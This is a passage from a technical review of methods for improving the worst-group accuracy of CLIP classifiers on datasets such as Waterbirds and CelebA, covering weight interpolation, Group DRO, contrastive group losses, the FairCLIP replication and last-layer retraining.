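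Lin and colleagues' theory suggests why averaging weights can work better than averaging scores. In their two-layer model, averaging scores gives a feature that both networks use twice the weight of an unshared one, while averaging each layer's weights gives it four times the weight. This extra weight helps if the shared features are mostly reliable. But if both the zero-shot and fine-tuned encoders rely on a spurious feature such as the background, averaging their weights could strengthen that reliance. Comparing weight averages and score averages of the same two models on each Waterbirds group would be a straightforward test.

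The benefit of interpolation also depends on how the encoder was fine-tuned. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, covered parts of the training images with patches from other images and trained the encoder to respond to these altered images as the original CLIP does. With ViT-B/32, this gave 77.5% on ImageNet and 53.1% on the variants, better than ordinary fine-tuning followed by WiSE-FT (76.6% and 52.4%). Adding WiSE-FT to their method raised accuracy on the variants only when α was close to 1, and those values lowered accuracy on ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their training moved the weights out of the region where averaging works. Their encoder may also have already kept most of what the zero-shot weights could contribute.

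More recent fine-tuning methods aim to preserve the zero-shot model's behaviour more selectively. *StarFT* found that fine-tuning on ImageNet with CLIP's own image-text loss lowered accuracy on both minority groups of Waterbirds. WiSE-FT would move every weight back towards its zero-shot value by the same fraction, including weights that had learned something useful. *StarFT* instead adds phrases such as "in the mountains" to the class descriptions during training, and penalises departures from the zero-shot model's responses to these descriptions. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 14.3 points. A language model generated the phrases, so training needs no group labels, but the method can only protect against attributes that appear in the phrases.

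### Who chooses α

Zhang and Ré tried eleven values of α and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images. Choosing α this way requires group labels for those images. For a probe, trying more values takes almost no extra compute, because one can store both classifiers' scores and average them again for each value.

The choice of validation measure matters more than the number of α values tried. On CelebA, the ResNet-50 probe has an average accuracy of 94.7%, while the mixture with the highest worst-group accuracy has an average of 88.6%. Choosing α by average accuracy would therefore give weights close to the probe's and lose most of the benefit for blond men.

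Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the task, and leave finding the best value for a particular target to future work. That default needs no group labels, but the evidence for it is based on average accuracy. In the invented example above, α = 0.5 gives the blond man a margin of −0.3, so the mixture misclassifies him.

How well a fixed default works also depends on how confident the trained model is. Lin and colleagues found that CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet was far too confident on unfamiliar images. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because they fool an ordinary classifier, its accuracy was 37% but its average confidence was above 70%. Such a model dominates the weight average even where it is wrong. To counter this, they fine-tuned with softened labels and blended images, which discourage extreme scores. With ViT-B/16, this raised the averaged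 model's accuracy on the five ImageNet variants from 63.0% to 64.9%. Dividing the fine-tuned weights by a constant worked nearly as well, which suggests that much of the gain came from putting the two models on a similar scale.

For a linear probe, dividing the trained weights by a constant gives the same decisions as using a smaller α. If a probe assigns a very high probability to "not blond" for blond men, the useful values of α could therefore be well below 0.5, and a search should use finer steps near zero.

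## Fine-tuning objectives that use groups

WiSE-FT needs group labels only to choose α. Other methods use groups in the training loss. Group DRO can do this for any classifier. Yang and colleagues add group terms to CLIP's image-text loss, as does FairCLIP, a method for medical images.

### How Group DRO works

With L_g(θ) as the average loss on group g, Sagawa and colleagues write the objective as

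$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where the weights q_g are at least zero and add up to one. The two sides are equal because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the worst group. Training adjusts q and θ in turn:

1. Pick a group g at random, with equal chances for all groups, draw a training image from it, and compute its loss ℓ.
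2. Multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), then divide all the weights by their sum.
3. Take a gradient step scaled by the group's weight, θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ.

The step size η_q sets how quickly the weights change. This invented example uses η_q = 0.1, keeps the losses fixed, and updates every group's weight once per round.

| Group | Loss | Weight at start | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
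|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 25% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 1.0 | 25% | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 2.0 | 25% | 58.8% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.3 | 25% | 10.7% | 0.0% |

Under ERM, waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%, their share of the training set. A gradual update instead changes the group weights during training. In real training, the loss on waterbirds on land falls as their weight grows, and the weight then moves to whichever group has become the worst. Training only on the current worst group would be simpler, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of that kind unstable in some settings. Their gradual update changes the running time by less than 5%.

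### Why it needs strong regularisation

A large network can fit every training image. All group losses are then close to zero, so Group DRO's weighting of them has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues showed this by fully fine-tuning ResNet-50 networks without CLIP pretraining under three settings. The figures are worst-group test accuracies.

| Setting | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
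|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, ERM and Group DRO both reached at least 99.9% training accuracy on every group. Group DRO improved worst-group test accuracy over ERM by 17 points on Waterbirds but not at all on CelebA. The strong penalty, 10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA, prevented the networks from fitting every training image. Under ERM, the resulting errors fell mostly on the rare groups, and Group DRO avoided this.

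Regularisation alone therefore makes ERM worse. On Waterbirds, the early-stopped ERM network had 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% worst-group accuracy, almost the same as Zhang and Ré's puzzling ResNet-50 probe (93.5% and 7.9%). This further supports the idea that their probe had too little training, though the evidence comes from a different kind of model.

A linear probe on frozen CLIP embeddings has far fewer parameters than a fine-tuned model, so it may need less regularisation. On CelebA it can't fit all 162,770 training images, and the group losses stay well above zero.

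Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, this gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g, where n_g is the group's size, to each group's loss when looking for the worst group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

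### Fixed weights as a simpler alternative

A simpler way to use group labels is to sample every group equally often without adjusting the loss weights. Sagawa and colleagues compared this method with ERM and Group DRO after a wider search over settings. Their comparison included MultiNLI, a text task in which the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another.

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
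|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling provided most of the gain on the two image datasets but failed on MultiNLI, where the rare group seems to have received too much weight. Equal sampling weights all groups equally even when some are harder, whereas Group DRO gives more weight to groups with higher loss.

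For a linear probe, the difference between Group DRO and training with fixed weights is smaller in principle. The probe's usual loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, there is a fixed set of weights for which the Group DRO solution is among the minimisers of the weighted loss. Finding those weights is as hard as solving the Group DRO problem, though. For deep networks, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, Group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives 1.0.

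Later comparisons are less favourable to Group DRO. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists results for ordinary ResNet-50 networks from the benchmark *Change is Hard*. Group DRO scored 78.6% on Waterbirds, 89.0% on CelebA and 85.6% on MetaShift, while a resampling method scored 77.7%, 87.4% and 85.6%. The same method on the same architecture can score 78.6% or 91.4% on Waterbirds, so tuning matters more than the choice between Group DRO and resampling.

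Park and colleagues, who didn't test CLIP, add a penalty to the worst-group loss. They use the average embedding of each group to compute one direction that separates backgrounds within a class and another that separates classes on the same background. The penalty discourages the classifier from using the first direction and encourages it to use the second. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.2%, no better than the best Group DRO result of Sagawa and colleagues. The penalty helped more when a group was missing from the training data. On coloured digits with one group removed, worst-group accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 44.1% for Group DRO, which can't give more weight to a group that has no training images.

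### Group terms added to the CLIP loss

Yang and colleagues, who train only CLIP's final projections, found in preliminary tests that this gave better average and worst-group accuracy than training the encoders. They turn each label into a caption with OpenAI's 80 templates and continue training with CLIP's image-text loss, to which they add contrastive terms. For an embedding z_i, with a set P of embeddings that should be close to it and a set Q that should be far away, each term has the form

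$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{e^{\langle z_i,z_p\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k\in P\cup Q} e^{\langle z_i,z_k\rangle/\tau}} .$$

The terms differ in what they compare and in how they form P and Q.

| Term | Compares | Pulls together | Pushes apart | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image contrast | images | same class | different classes | class labels |
| Language contrast | captions | same class | different classes | class names |
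| Spurious image loss | images | same group | different groups | attribute label on every image |
| Spurious language loss | captions | same group | different groups | name of the attribute |

Their main experiments use both class contrasts and one of the two spurious losses. The image version therefore needs the same labels as Group DRO. The language version needs only phrases such as "water background", because it works on captions. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless counts the method among those that need attribute labels in training, and Zhu and colleagues do the same for both versions.

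The language version still uses group labels, because Yang and colleagues stopped training at the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images. Someone must also identify the spurious attribute. To do this, they ran an object detector over the training images, measured how much CLIP's accuracy dropped when each detected object was absent, and had a person judge which objects were spurious. On ImageNet, they found that CLIP often recognises a baby's pacifier only when a baby is in the picture.

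The spurious image loss pushes waterbirds on water away from waterbirds on land, even though the image contrast pulls all waterbirds together. It presumably helps because it also separates waterbirds from landbirds on the same background. The paper's formal definition is looser than its examples, since it groups images by attribute alone, which would pull together all birds on water.

### Most of the gain comes without group terms

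The results on Waterbirds, with averages weighted by the training shares of the groups, are:

| Method | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, worst group | ViT-L/14 (336-pixel), average | ViT-L/14 (336-pixel), worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained CLIP | 90.8% | 44.9% | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| ERM | 93.5% | 54.4% | 96.8% | 58.1% |
| CLIP loss alone | 81.3% | 77.1% | 97.2% | 89.7% |
| Group DRO | 83.3% | 73.7% | 94.1% | 90.8% |
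| CLIP loss, class contrasts, spurious language loss | 84.7% | 77.5% | 97.1% | 89.7% |
| CLIP loss, class contrasts, spurious image loss | 83.2% | 77.5% | 96.9% | 90.5% |

The paper's abstract reports gains over ERM of 23 points with ResNet-50 and 32 points with the ViT. The CLIP loss alone, without any group term, accounts for 22.7 and 31.6 of those points. All the added terms together contribute 0.4 points with ResNet-50 and between 0 and 0.8 with the ViT, where 0.8 points is about five photographs in the worst group.

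An ablation with ResNet-50 doesn't show that the group terms help. Combinations of losses scored between 72.0% and 78.2%, and those without the image contrast (72.0% and 75.1%) did worse than the CLIP loss alone. Every combination that kept the class contrasts also included at least one spurious loss, so the experiment can't isolate what the spurious losses add.

Why the CLIP loss does so much better than ERM is less clear, but one reason follows from its formula. Suppose a batch contains n_c captions of class c, and captions of the same class have nearly the same embedding. If s_c is an image's score for class c, the image-to-text half of the CLIP loss for an image of class y is

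$$-\log\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_c n_c e^{s_c}} = \log n_y - \log\frac{e^{s_y+\log n_y}}{\sum_c e^{s_c+\log n_c}} .$$

The term log n_y doesn't depend on the weights, and the rest is balanced softmax, the correction for class frequency that helped rare classes on ImageNet-LT. So the CLIP loss corrects for class imbalance automatically. On Waterbirds, this lowers the odds by which a land background favors landbirds to about 19 to 1, from 62 to 1, which should help waterbirds on land, the ViT's worst group. It also raises the odds by which a water background favors waterbirds to 19 to 1, from about 6 to 1.

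With ResNet-50, higher worst-group accuracy came with lower accuracy on landbirds on land, which fits this explanation. Accuracy on that group was 93.4% before training and can be at most 83% afterwards, given an average of 81.3% and no group below 77.1%. The ViT, however, improved in both average and worst-group accuracy, and a threefold change in odds seems too small to explain all of its 32-point advantage over ERM. Different learning rates or starting points may also have contributed, since Yang and colleagues tuned ERM separately and describe it only as minimising the classification loss.

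The advantage of the CLIP loss did not carry over to their ImageNet tests. They trained ResNet-50 to tell pacifiers from water bottles, the class it most often confused with pacifiers. The CLIP loss alone raised worst-group accuracy from 30.8% to 91.7%, while ERM and the language version of their method each raised it to 96.2%. For can openers, where the spurious attribute is the can, all three lowered worst-group accuracy from 75.0% to 68.0%. The test set has only 50 images per class, so small differences mean little.

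### Does the model look at the bird?

Since accuracy hardly separates their method from the CLIP loss alone, Yang and colleagues point to where the model looks. They use Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that contribute to a class score. Their measure starts from the overlap between a heat map M and a box B around the bird,

$$\text{IoU}(M,B)=\frac{\sum \min(M,B)}{\sum \max(M,B)},$$

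summed over all pixels. The adjusted version, AIoU, compares the heat map of the correct class y with that of the wrong class whose map overlaps most:

$$\text{AIoU}=\frac{\text{IoU}(M_y,B)}{\text{IoU}(M_y,B)+\max_{y'\neq y}\text{IoU}(M_{y'},B)} .$$

A score of 0.5 means both maps cover the bird equally well. In the table, "worst group" is the group with the lowest accuracy.

| AIoU | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, worst group | ViT-L/14 (336-pixel), average | ViT-L/14 (336-pixel), worst group |
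|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained CLIP | 0.507 | 0.479 | 0.579 | 0.551 |
| ERM | 0.514 | 0.139 | 0.636 | 0.680 |
| CLIP loss alone | 0.510 | 0.128 | 0.687 | 0.697 |
| Group DRO | 0.509 | 0.274 | 0.669 | 0.644 |
| With spurious language loss | 0.628 | 0.499 | 0.698 | 0.711 |
| With spurious image loss | 0.654 | 0.587 | 0.716 | 0.709 |

With ResNet-50, the added terms clearly change the heat maps, but a higher AIoU doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies more on the bird. AIoU is a ratio, so a map that barely overlaps the bird still scores 0.83 if its overlap is 0.05 and the other map's is 0.01.

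A bigger problem is that a classifier can get a low AIoU without using the background. After training with the CLIP loss alone, ResNet-50 scores about 0.1 on both landbird groups and about 0.9 on both waterbird groups, a gap hidden by the average of 0.51. In all four groups, then, the map for "waterbird" covers the bird about nine times as well as the map for "landbird". With two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference between the class scores, so a classifier could check every bird for webbed feet and answer "landbird" when it finds none. It would then get a low AIoU on landbirds.

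AIoU also does not track accuracy. On the worst group, ERM and the CLIP loss alone have nearly the same AIoU with ResNet-50, but their accuracies differ by 23 points. With the ViT, ERM has a higher AIoU than Group DRO, but its accuracy is 33 points lower. A more direct test would be to paste the same bird onto different backgrounds and count how often the prediction changes.

### What group labels buy on other datasets

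Zhu and colleagues list worst-group accuracies on three datasets for Group DRO and both versions of Yang and colleagues' method, using the standard ViT-L/14.

| Dataset and encoder | Zero-shot | Group DRO | Spurious image loss | Spurious language loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 54.2% | 75.1% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 26.5% | 90.8% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 55.0% | 84.1% | 75.2% | 75.6% |
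| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 27.0% | 88.3% | 86.1% | 87.8% |
| MetaShift, ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 83.2% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| MetaShift, ViT-L/14 | 93.2% | 93.9% | 92.3% | 93.1% |

Group labels help more with the larger encoder. With ViT-L/14, Group DRO beat the text-only correction of Chuang and colleagues by 22 points on Waterbirds and 12 on CelebA, while with ResNet-50 the correction came within two points of Group DRO on both datasets. On MetaShift with ResNet-50, all three methods did worse than the zero-shot classifier, even though they used group labels or attribute names.

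ResNet-50's embeddings allow better results than this. Zhu and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict the group instead of the class. They corrected for group sizes the way balanced softmax corrects for class sizes, then summed the weights of the groups in each class. With true group labels, this probe scored 86.8% on Waterbirds, 91.5% on CelebA and 91.3% on MetaShift. Their main method does the same with guessed groups. Last-layer retraining uses true group labels more simply, by balancing the data.

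### FairCLIP and its failed replication

A fine-tuning objective can also try to make groups look alike to the model, without measuring its errors on each. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *FairCLIP*, did this for glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Their dataset pairs a retinal scan with a doctor's note for each of 10,000 patients, of whom 7,690 are White, 1,491 Black and 819 Asian. They fine-tune CLIP on scans and summarised notes with the loss

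$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda\sum_{a} d\left(D, D_a\right).$$

D is the distribution of similarity between a patient's scan and note across all patients, and D_a is the same distribution within group a. The distance d is the Sinkhorn distance, which is roughly how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The trained model diagnoses patients zero-shot by comparing each scan with "A photo of glaucoma" and "A photo of non-glaucoma". Luo and colleagues reported that the penalty improved accuracy and fairness.

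This objective may not make error rates more equal across groups. Its penalty acts on the similarity between scans and notes, but a diagnosis depends on whether a scan is closer to the glaucoma prompt or to the other prompt. Two groups can have identical distributions of scan-note similarity and very different error rates.

In *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) repeated each experiment three times and measured AUC, the probability that a patient with glaucoma gets a higher score than one without. A linear probe on CLIP's embeddings had a higher AUC for men (80.1%) than for women (73.5%), and for Asian patients (80.1%) than for White (76.9%) or Black patients (73.4%). Its AUC was also higher for non-Hispanic patients and for Spanish speakers, as Luo and colleagues had found. Bakker and colleagues say their results only weakly support the original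 claim about bias, because the results varied between runs and some groups are tiny. Spanish speakers make up 1.7% of the dataset, or roughly 34 of the 2,000 test patients.

The benefit of FairCLIP did not replicate in experiments that used the official code but chose models on validation data. The table compares FairCLIP with ordinary fine-tuning for ViT-B/16.

| Attribute in the penalty | Overall AUC, ordinary | Overall AUC, FairCLIP | Lowest group AUC, ordinary | Lowest group AUC, FairCLIP |
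|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 70.1% | 66.3% | 68.7% (White) | 64.5% (White) |
| Gender | 70.1% | 65.7% | 67.2% (women) | 63.2% (women) |
| Ethnicity | 70.1% | 65.3% | 59.8% (Hispanic) | 55.9% (Hispanic) |
| Language | 70.1% | 64.2% | 62.0% (other languages) | 50.9% (Spanish) |

Standard deviations between runs were about 1 to 4 points, so each difference on its own is uncertain, but FairCLIP did worse in all eight comparisons. An AUC of 50.9% is hardly better than guessing. With ViT-L/14, overall AUC fell for race and gender and rose slightly for ethnicity and language. FairCLIP did better on some other fairness measures. With ViT-B/16, for example, it reduced the difference between ethnic groups in how often the model predicts glaucoma, though that difference can shrink without the diagnoses becoming more accurate.

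The penalty did make the distributions more alike. For Black patients, the Sinkhorn distance was about 12,000 after ordinary fine-tuning and 31 with FairCLIP. The method therefore failed because closer distributions did not lead to fairer diagnoses.

Bakker and colleagues also found that the official code differs from the published method. The code adds up the squared similarities between each scan and every note in the batch, while the published method compares each scan with its own note. The code also chose the best model on the test set, which tends to inflate scores and may explain part of the original gain. When they corrected the code to match the published formula, overall AUC for language (71.0%) was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, while AUC was about equal for gender (70.0%) and much lower for race (59.5%) and ethnicity (62.2%).

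They then tested FairCLIP on predicting gender in FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by race. Applying the penalty to race raised AUC for Black people, the racial group with the lowest AUC, from 95.0% to 95.3%, with standard deviations of about 0.2 points.

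## Retraining the last layer on group-balanced data

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), introduced by Kirichenko and colleagues, fits a new final layer on a small held-out set and needs group labels only for that set. On CLIP embeddings, DFR does far better than an ordinary probe on CelebA and clearly better on Waterbirds, but its published scores for the same dataset differ by up to 10 points.

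### The procedure

1. Train a network by ERM, ignoring groups. Freeze it and discard its final layer.
2. Take held-out images with group labels. Keep all of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
3. Fit a logistic regression from scratch to the frozen features of this balanced set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with new random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

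Write B for the balanced set, h for an image's features and y for its class (+1 or −1). Step 3 minimises

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(h,y)\in B}\log\left(1+e^{-y(w^\top h+b)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

The penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It sets many weights to exactly zero, so the classifier does not use the corresponding features. The penalty's strength, λ, is the only setting to tune.

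Averaging makes up for some of the discarded data. The Waterbirds validation set has 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on each background, so each draw uses 532 images. Ten draws use about 97% of the landbirds at least once. On CelebA, where the smallest validation group is 182 blond men, ten draws use only about a fifth of the people who aren't blond.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested DFR on ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the task. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about as high as with Group DRO. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on both datasets.

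### Do the features already contain the class?

DFR can work only if the frozen features contain the information that separates the classes in every group. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that they usually do, and that ordinary training goes wrong mainly in the final layer, which gives too much weight to background features.

Their most direct evidence is a test of trained networks on the same birds against a plain grey background. One network had trained on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test images but 94% on grey backgrounds, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The first network had therefore kept the features it needed to recognise birds, even though its training data contained no counterexamples. Some of these features may have come from ImageNet, which contains many birds.

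A second experiment trained small networks on images with a 0 or a 1 in the upper half and the object to classify in the lower half. When the digit always matched the class in training, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on the worst group. A new linear classifier, fitted to the same features on balanced data, did well if the objects were other digits or clothes, but not if they were cars and trucks, which are much harder to recognise than a 0 or a 1. When the digit did not match the class in 1% of the networks' training images, the new classifier did well in all three cases.

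Retraining the last layer has limits on larger tasks too. When an image's shape and texture indicate different classes, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies it by shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by training a new last layer on ImageNet photographs with altered textures. Training the whole network on those images gives 81.4%.

### What changes with CLIP

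CLIP's encoder has not been trained on the task, so DFR skips step 1 and becomes a linear probe fitted to group-balanced data. There is no biased final layer to correct, so success depends only on whether a good linear classifier exists for these embeddings. Zhang and Ré caution that one may not exist if the images differ greatly from CLIP's pretraining data, in which case the encoder may need training.

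There is also less reason to hold out data when the CLIP encoder is frozen. Kirichenko and colleagues got clearly worse results when they reused the training images to fit the last layer. This is probably because a fine-tuned network has already adapted to those images, so their features separate the classes more cleanly than those of new images. The frozen encoder hasn't adapted to the labels of either the training or the held-out set, so one can use whichever has more images of the smallest group.

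| Data to balance | Smallest group | Images after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, training set | 56 | 224 |
| Waterbirds, validation set | 133 | 532 |
| CelebA, training set | 1,387 | 5,548 |
| CelebA, validation set | 182 | 728 |

For CLIP, retraining on the balanced validation set works better on Waterbirds, while retraining on the balanced training set works much better on CelebA. The embeddings have 1,024 coordinates with ResNet-50 and 768 with ViT-L/14, so only the balanced CelebA training set has more images than coordinates. With fewer images than coordinates, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, and the result depends heavily on regularisation.

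### Results with true group labels

Two papers applied DFR to CLIP embeddings with true group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with Dai and Joshi's ordinary probes for comparison.

| Dataset and encoder | Ordinary probe, Dai and Joshi | DFR, Dai and Joshi | DFR, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet | 61.4% | 80.4% | 73.2% |
| Waterbirds, ViT | 72.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
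| CelebA, ResNet | 38.9% | 89.8% | 80.0% |
| CelebA, ViT | 47.2% | 89.4% | 85.6% |

DFR has higher worst-group accuracy than the ordinary probe in every comparison, by 42 to 51 points on CelebA in Dai and Joshi's experiments. In the same experiments, it lowered average accuracy by about 4 points on CelebA but only 0.4 on Waterbirds with the ViT. On MetaShift, Zhu and colleagues got 83.1% with ResNet-50 and 92.3% with ViT-L/14. Both results are better than their ordinary probes but slightly below zero-shot.

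The methods in the two papers may differ slightly. Dai and Joshi describe DFR as giving rare groups more weight in the loss, whereas the original method discards images from the larger groups. Dai and Joshi may also have used a different ResNet.

On CelebA, part of the disagreement could come from the threshold for calling someone blond. Zhu and colleagues' two scores each match a whole number of the 180 blond men in the test set (144 and 154), so blond men were probably still their worst group. Dai and Joshi's scores don't, so their worst group was a different one. With the ResNet, their classifier also had lower average accuracy, 91.4% compared with 92.8%. It seems to have labeled people blond more readily.

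In Zhu and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50, DFR gained surprisingly little from true group labels. Its scores are slightly below those that Chuang and colleagues reached by correcting the prompts, without any training images. The embeddings can support higher scores, since the probe that Zhu and colleagues trained on every training image to predict true groups did more than 11 points better on both datasets. Lack of data could explain DFR's result on Waterbirds. Zhu and colleagues list DFR among the methods that need group labels in the training set, and if they balanced that set by discarding images, the Waterbirds classifier had 224 images to learn from. This explanation is less convincing on CelebA, where 5,548 would remain.

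Dai and Joshi also applied DFR to 29 CelebA attributes that are unevenly distributed between men and women, using ViT-L/14. Worst-group accuracy exceeded 75% for more than 25 of them, where guessing would give 50%, and exceeded 95% for the five easiest. The easy attributes included eyeglasses, baldness and hats, and the hard ones included straight hair and narrow eyes. People are likely to disagree about what counts as narrow eyes, so some of the errors on the hard attributes may come from inconsistent labels rather than information missing from the embeddings.

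They treat DFR as roughly the best a linear classifier can do. Zhu and colleagues' group-predicting probe suggests that this underestimates CLIP's embeddings, at least with ResNet-50.

### Balancing guessed groups

Zhang and Ré tested DFR without group labels for training. They guessed the groups from the zero-shot classifier, treating the images it got right and the images it got wrong as separate groups. They then balanced the groups by discarding images (subsampling) or by repeating images from the smaller groups (upsampling).

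| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary probe | Guessed groups, subsampling | Guessed groups, upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 51.3% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 65.9% | 51.9% | 65.9% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 11.9% | 76.9% | 89.6% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 28.3% | 76.3% | 83.7% |
| Living-17, ResNet-50 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 44.0% |
| Living-17, ViT-L/14 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 78.7% |

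On Waterbirds, even the better version is 9 points below Zhu and colleagues' DFR with ResNet-50 and 24 points below it with ViT-L/14. The group accuracies that Yang and colleagues measured for a closely related ViT-L/14 may explain these gaps. That zero-shot classifier misclassifies 66% of the 56 waterbirds on land, but also 44% of the 1,057 waterbirds on water. So only about 7% of the waterbirds it gets wrong are on land, and a "minority group" made up of its errors consists almost entirely of ordinary waterbirds on water. With ResNet-50, about 20% of the misclassified waterbirds would be on land.

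Balancing on guessed groups worked much better on CelebA, where the best score, 89.6%, equals the one Dai and Joshi got with true group labels. Taking equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly classified examples from each class also makes the classes equal in size, and class imbalance is a large part of the problem on CelebA. On Living-17, where the ordinary probe already does well, balancing either made no difference or made results worse.

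### Balancing classes instead of groups

If class imbalance is much of the problem, balancing the classes might be enough, and that needs no group labels. LaBonte and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning networks on each task, then retraining the last layer on half of the validation set, sampling each class equally often. MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, already has classes of equal size.

| Worst-group accuracy | Class-balanced ERM | Class-balanced retraining | SELF | DFR |
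|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.9% | 92.6% | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 67.2% | 73.7% | 83.9% | 87.0% |
| MultiNLI | 69.2% | 64.7% | 70.7% | 70.8% |

In the Waterbirds validation set, each class already has equal numbers of images on land and on water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. The Waterbirds result therefore doesn't show that group labels are unnecessary, because whoever built the validation set had in effect already used them.

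CelebA is a fairer test. Balancing the classes in its validation set divides the odds against blond hair by 5.5 for both men and women. The classifier becomes more likely to label anyone blond, but it still requires about 15 times stronger evidence for a man than for a woman. Only balancing the groups removes that difference, which fits the 13-point gap between class-balanced retraining and DFR.

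SELF (selective last-layer fine-tuning) closes most of this gap. It compares the finished network with a copy from earlier in training and needs class labels only for images on which the two disagree, because these come disproportionately from the worst group. It then fine-tunes the existing last layer on these labeled images, which make up less than 3% of the held-out images and sometimes number as few as 20. LaBonte and colleagues still chose SELF's settings using group labels on the other half of the validation set, though they report that 1% of those labels is enough.

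SELF doesn't transfer directly to CLIP because a frozen encoder has no earlier version from the same task. One could instead compare early and late versions of a linear probe, but LaBonte and colleagues didn't test this.

### Does retraining help without better balance?

LaBonte and colleagues also reported a "free lunch". They trained the network on one part of the training data and retrained its last layer on the rest with balanced classes. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17% over class-balanced training on all the data, although both parts had the same group imbalance.

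Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why the method works. Their first hypothesis was that training pulls the features of each class towards a single point, which the majority group dominates, while the features of held-out images stay spread out. Retraining on the held-out features could then find a max-margin classifier that treats the groups more equally. The experiments didn't support this. The features did not collapse even when training ran three times as long as usual, and after ten times the usual number of steps the retrained layer was still some way from the max-margin solution. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy.

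They then varied the balance of the training and held-out sets separately, while keeping the amount of data constant. The minority groups ranged from 5% of the size of the majority groups to the same size. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and did harm when it was worse balanced. A retrained layer scored about as well as a whole network trained on data with the same balance. Across these settings, the two scores correlated above 0.9 on Waterbirds and at about 0.75 on CelebA.

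This mostly explains the free lunch. The original comparison on CelebA used a baseline that showed images of the smaller class more often. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* had found that training the whole network this way makes worst-group accuracy collapse. Retraining only the last layer reversed the collapse. Hill and colleagues give a similar explanation for AFR, a last-layer method that gives more weight to images the network gets wrong. They say these weights balance the groups indirectly.

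The finding should also apply to CLIP, perhaps more clearly, though none of these networks was CLIP. If the encoder is frozen from the start, an ordinary probe and a "retrained" one differ only in their training data. Training the probe on held-out images instead of the original training images should therefore not help if the group balance is the same.

How the data is balanced can matter as much as whether it is balanced. Using true group labels on CelebA, Hill and colleagues found that discarding images consistently beat repeating them or increasing their weight. Zhang and Ré's table shows the reverse order, with repeating images performing best on CelebA for both encoders. Zhang and Ré used inferred groups and CLIP features, so both results could be right, but neither can safely be generalized.

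### How much weight should rare images get?

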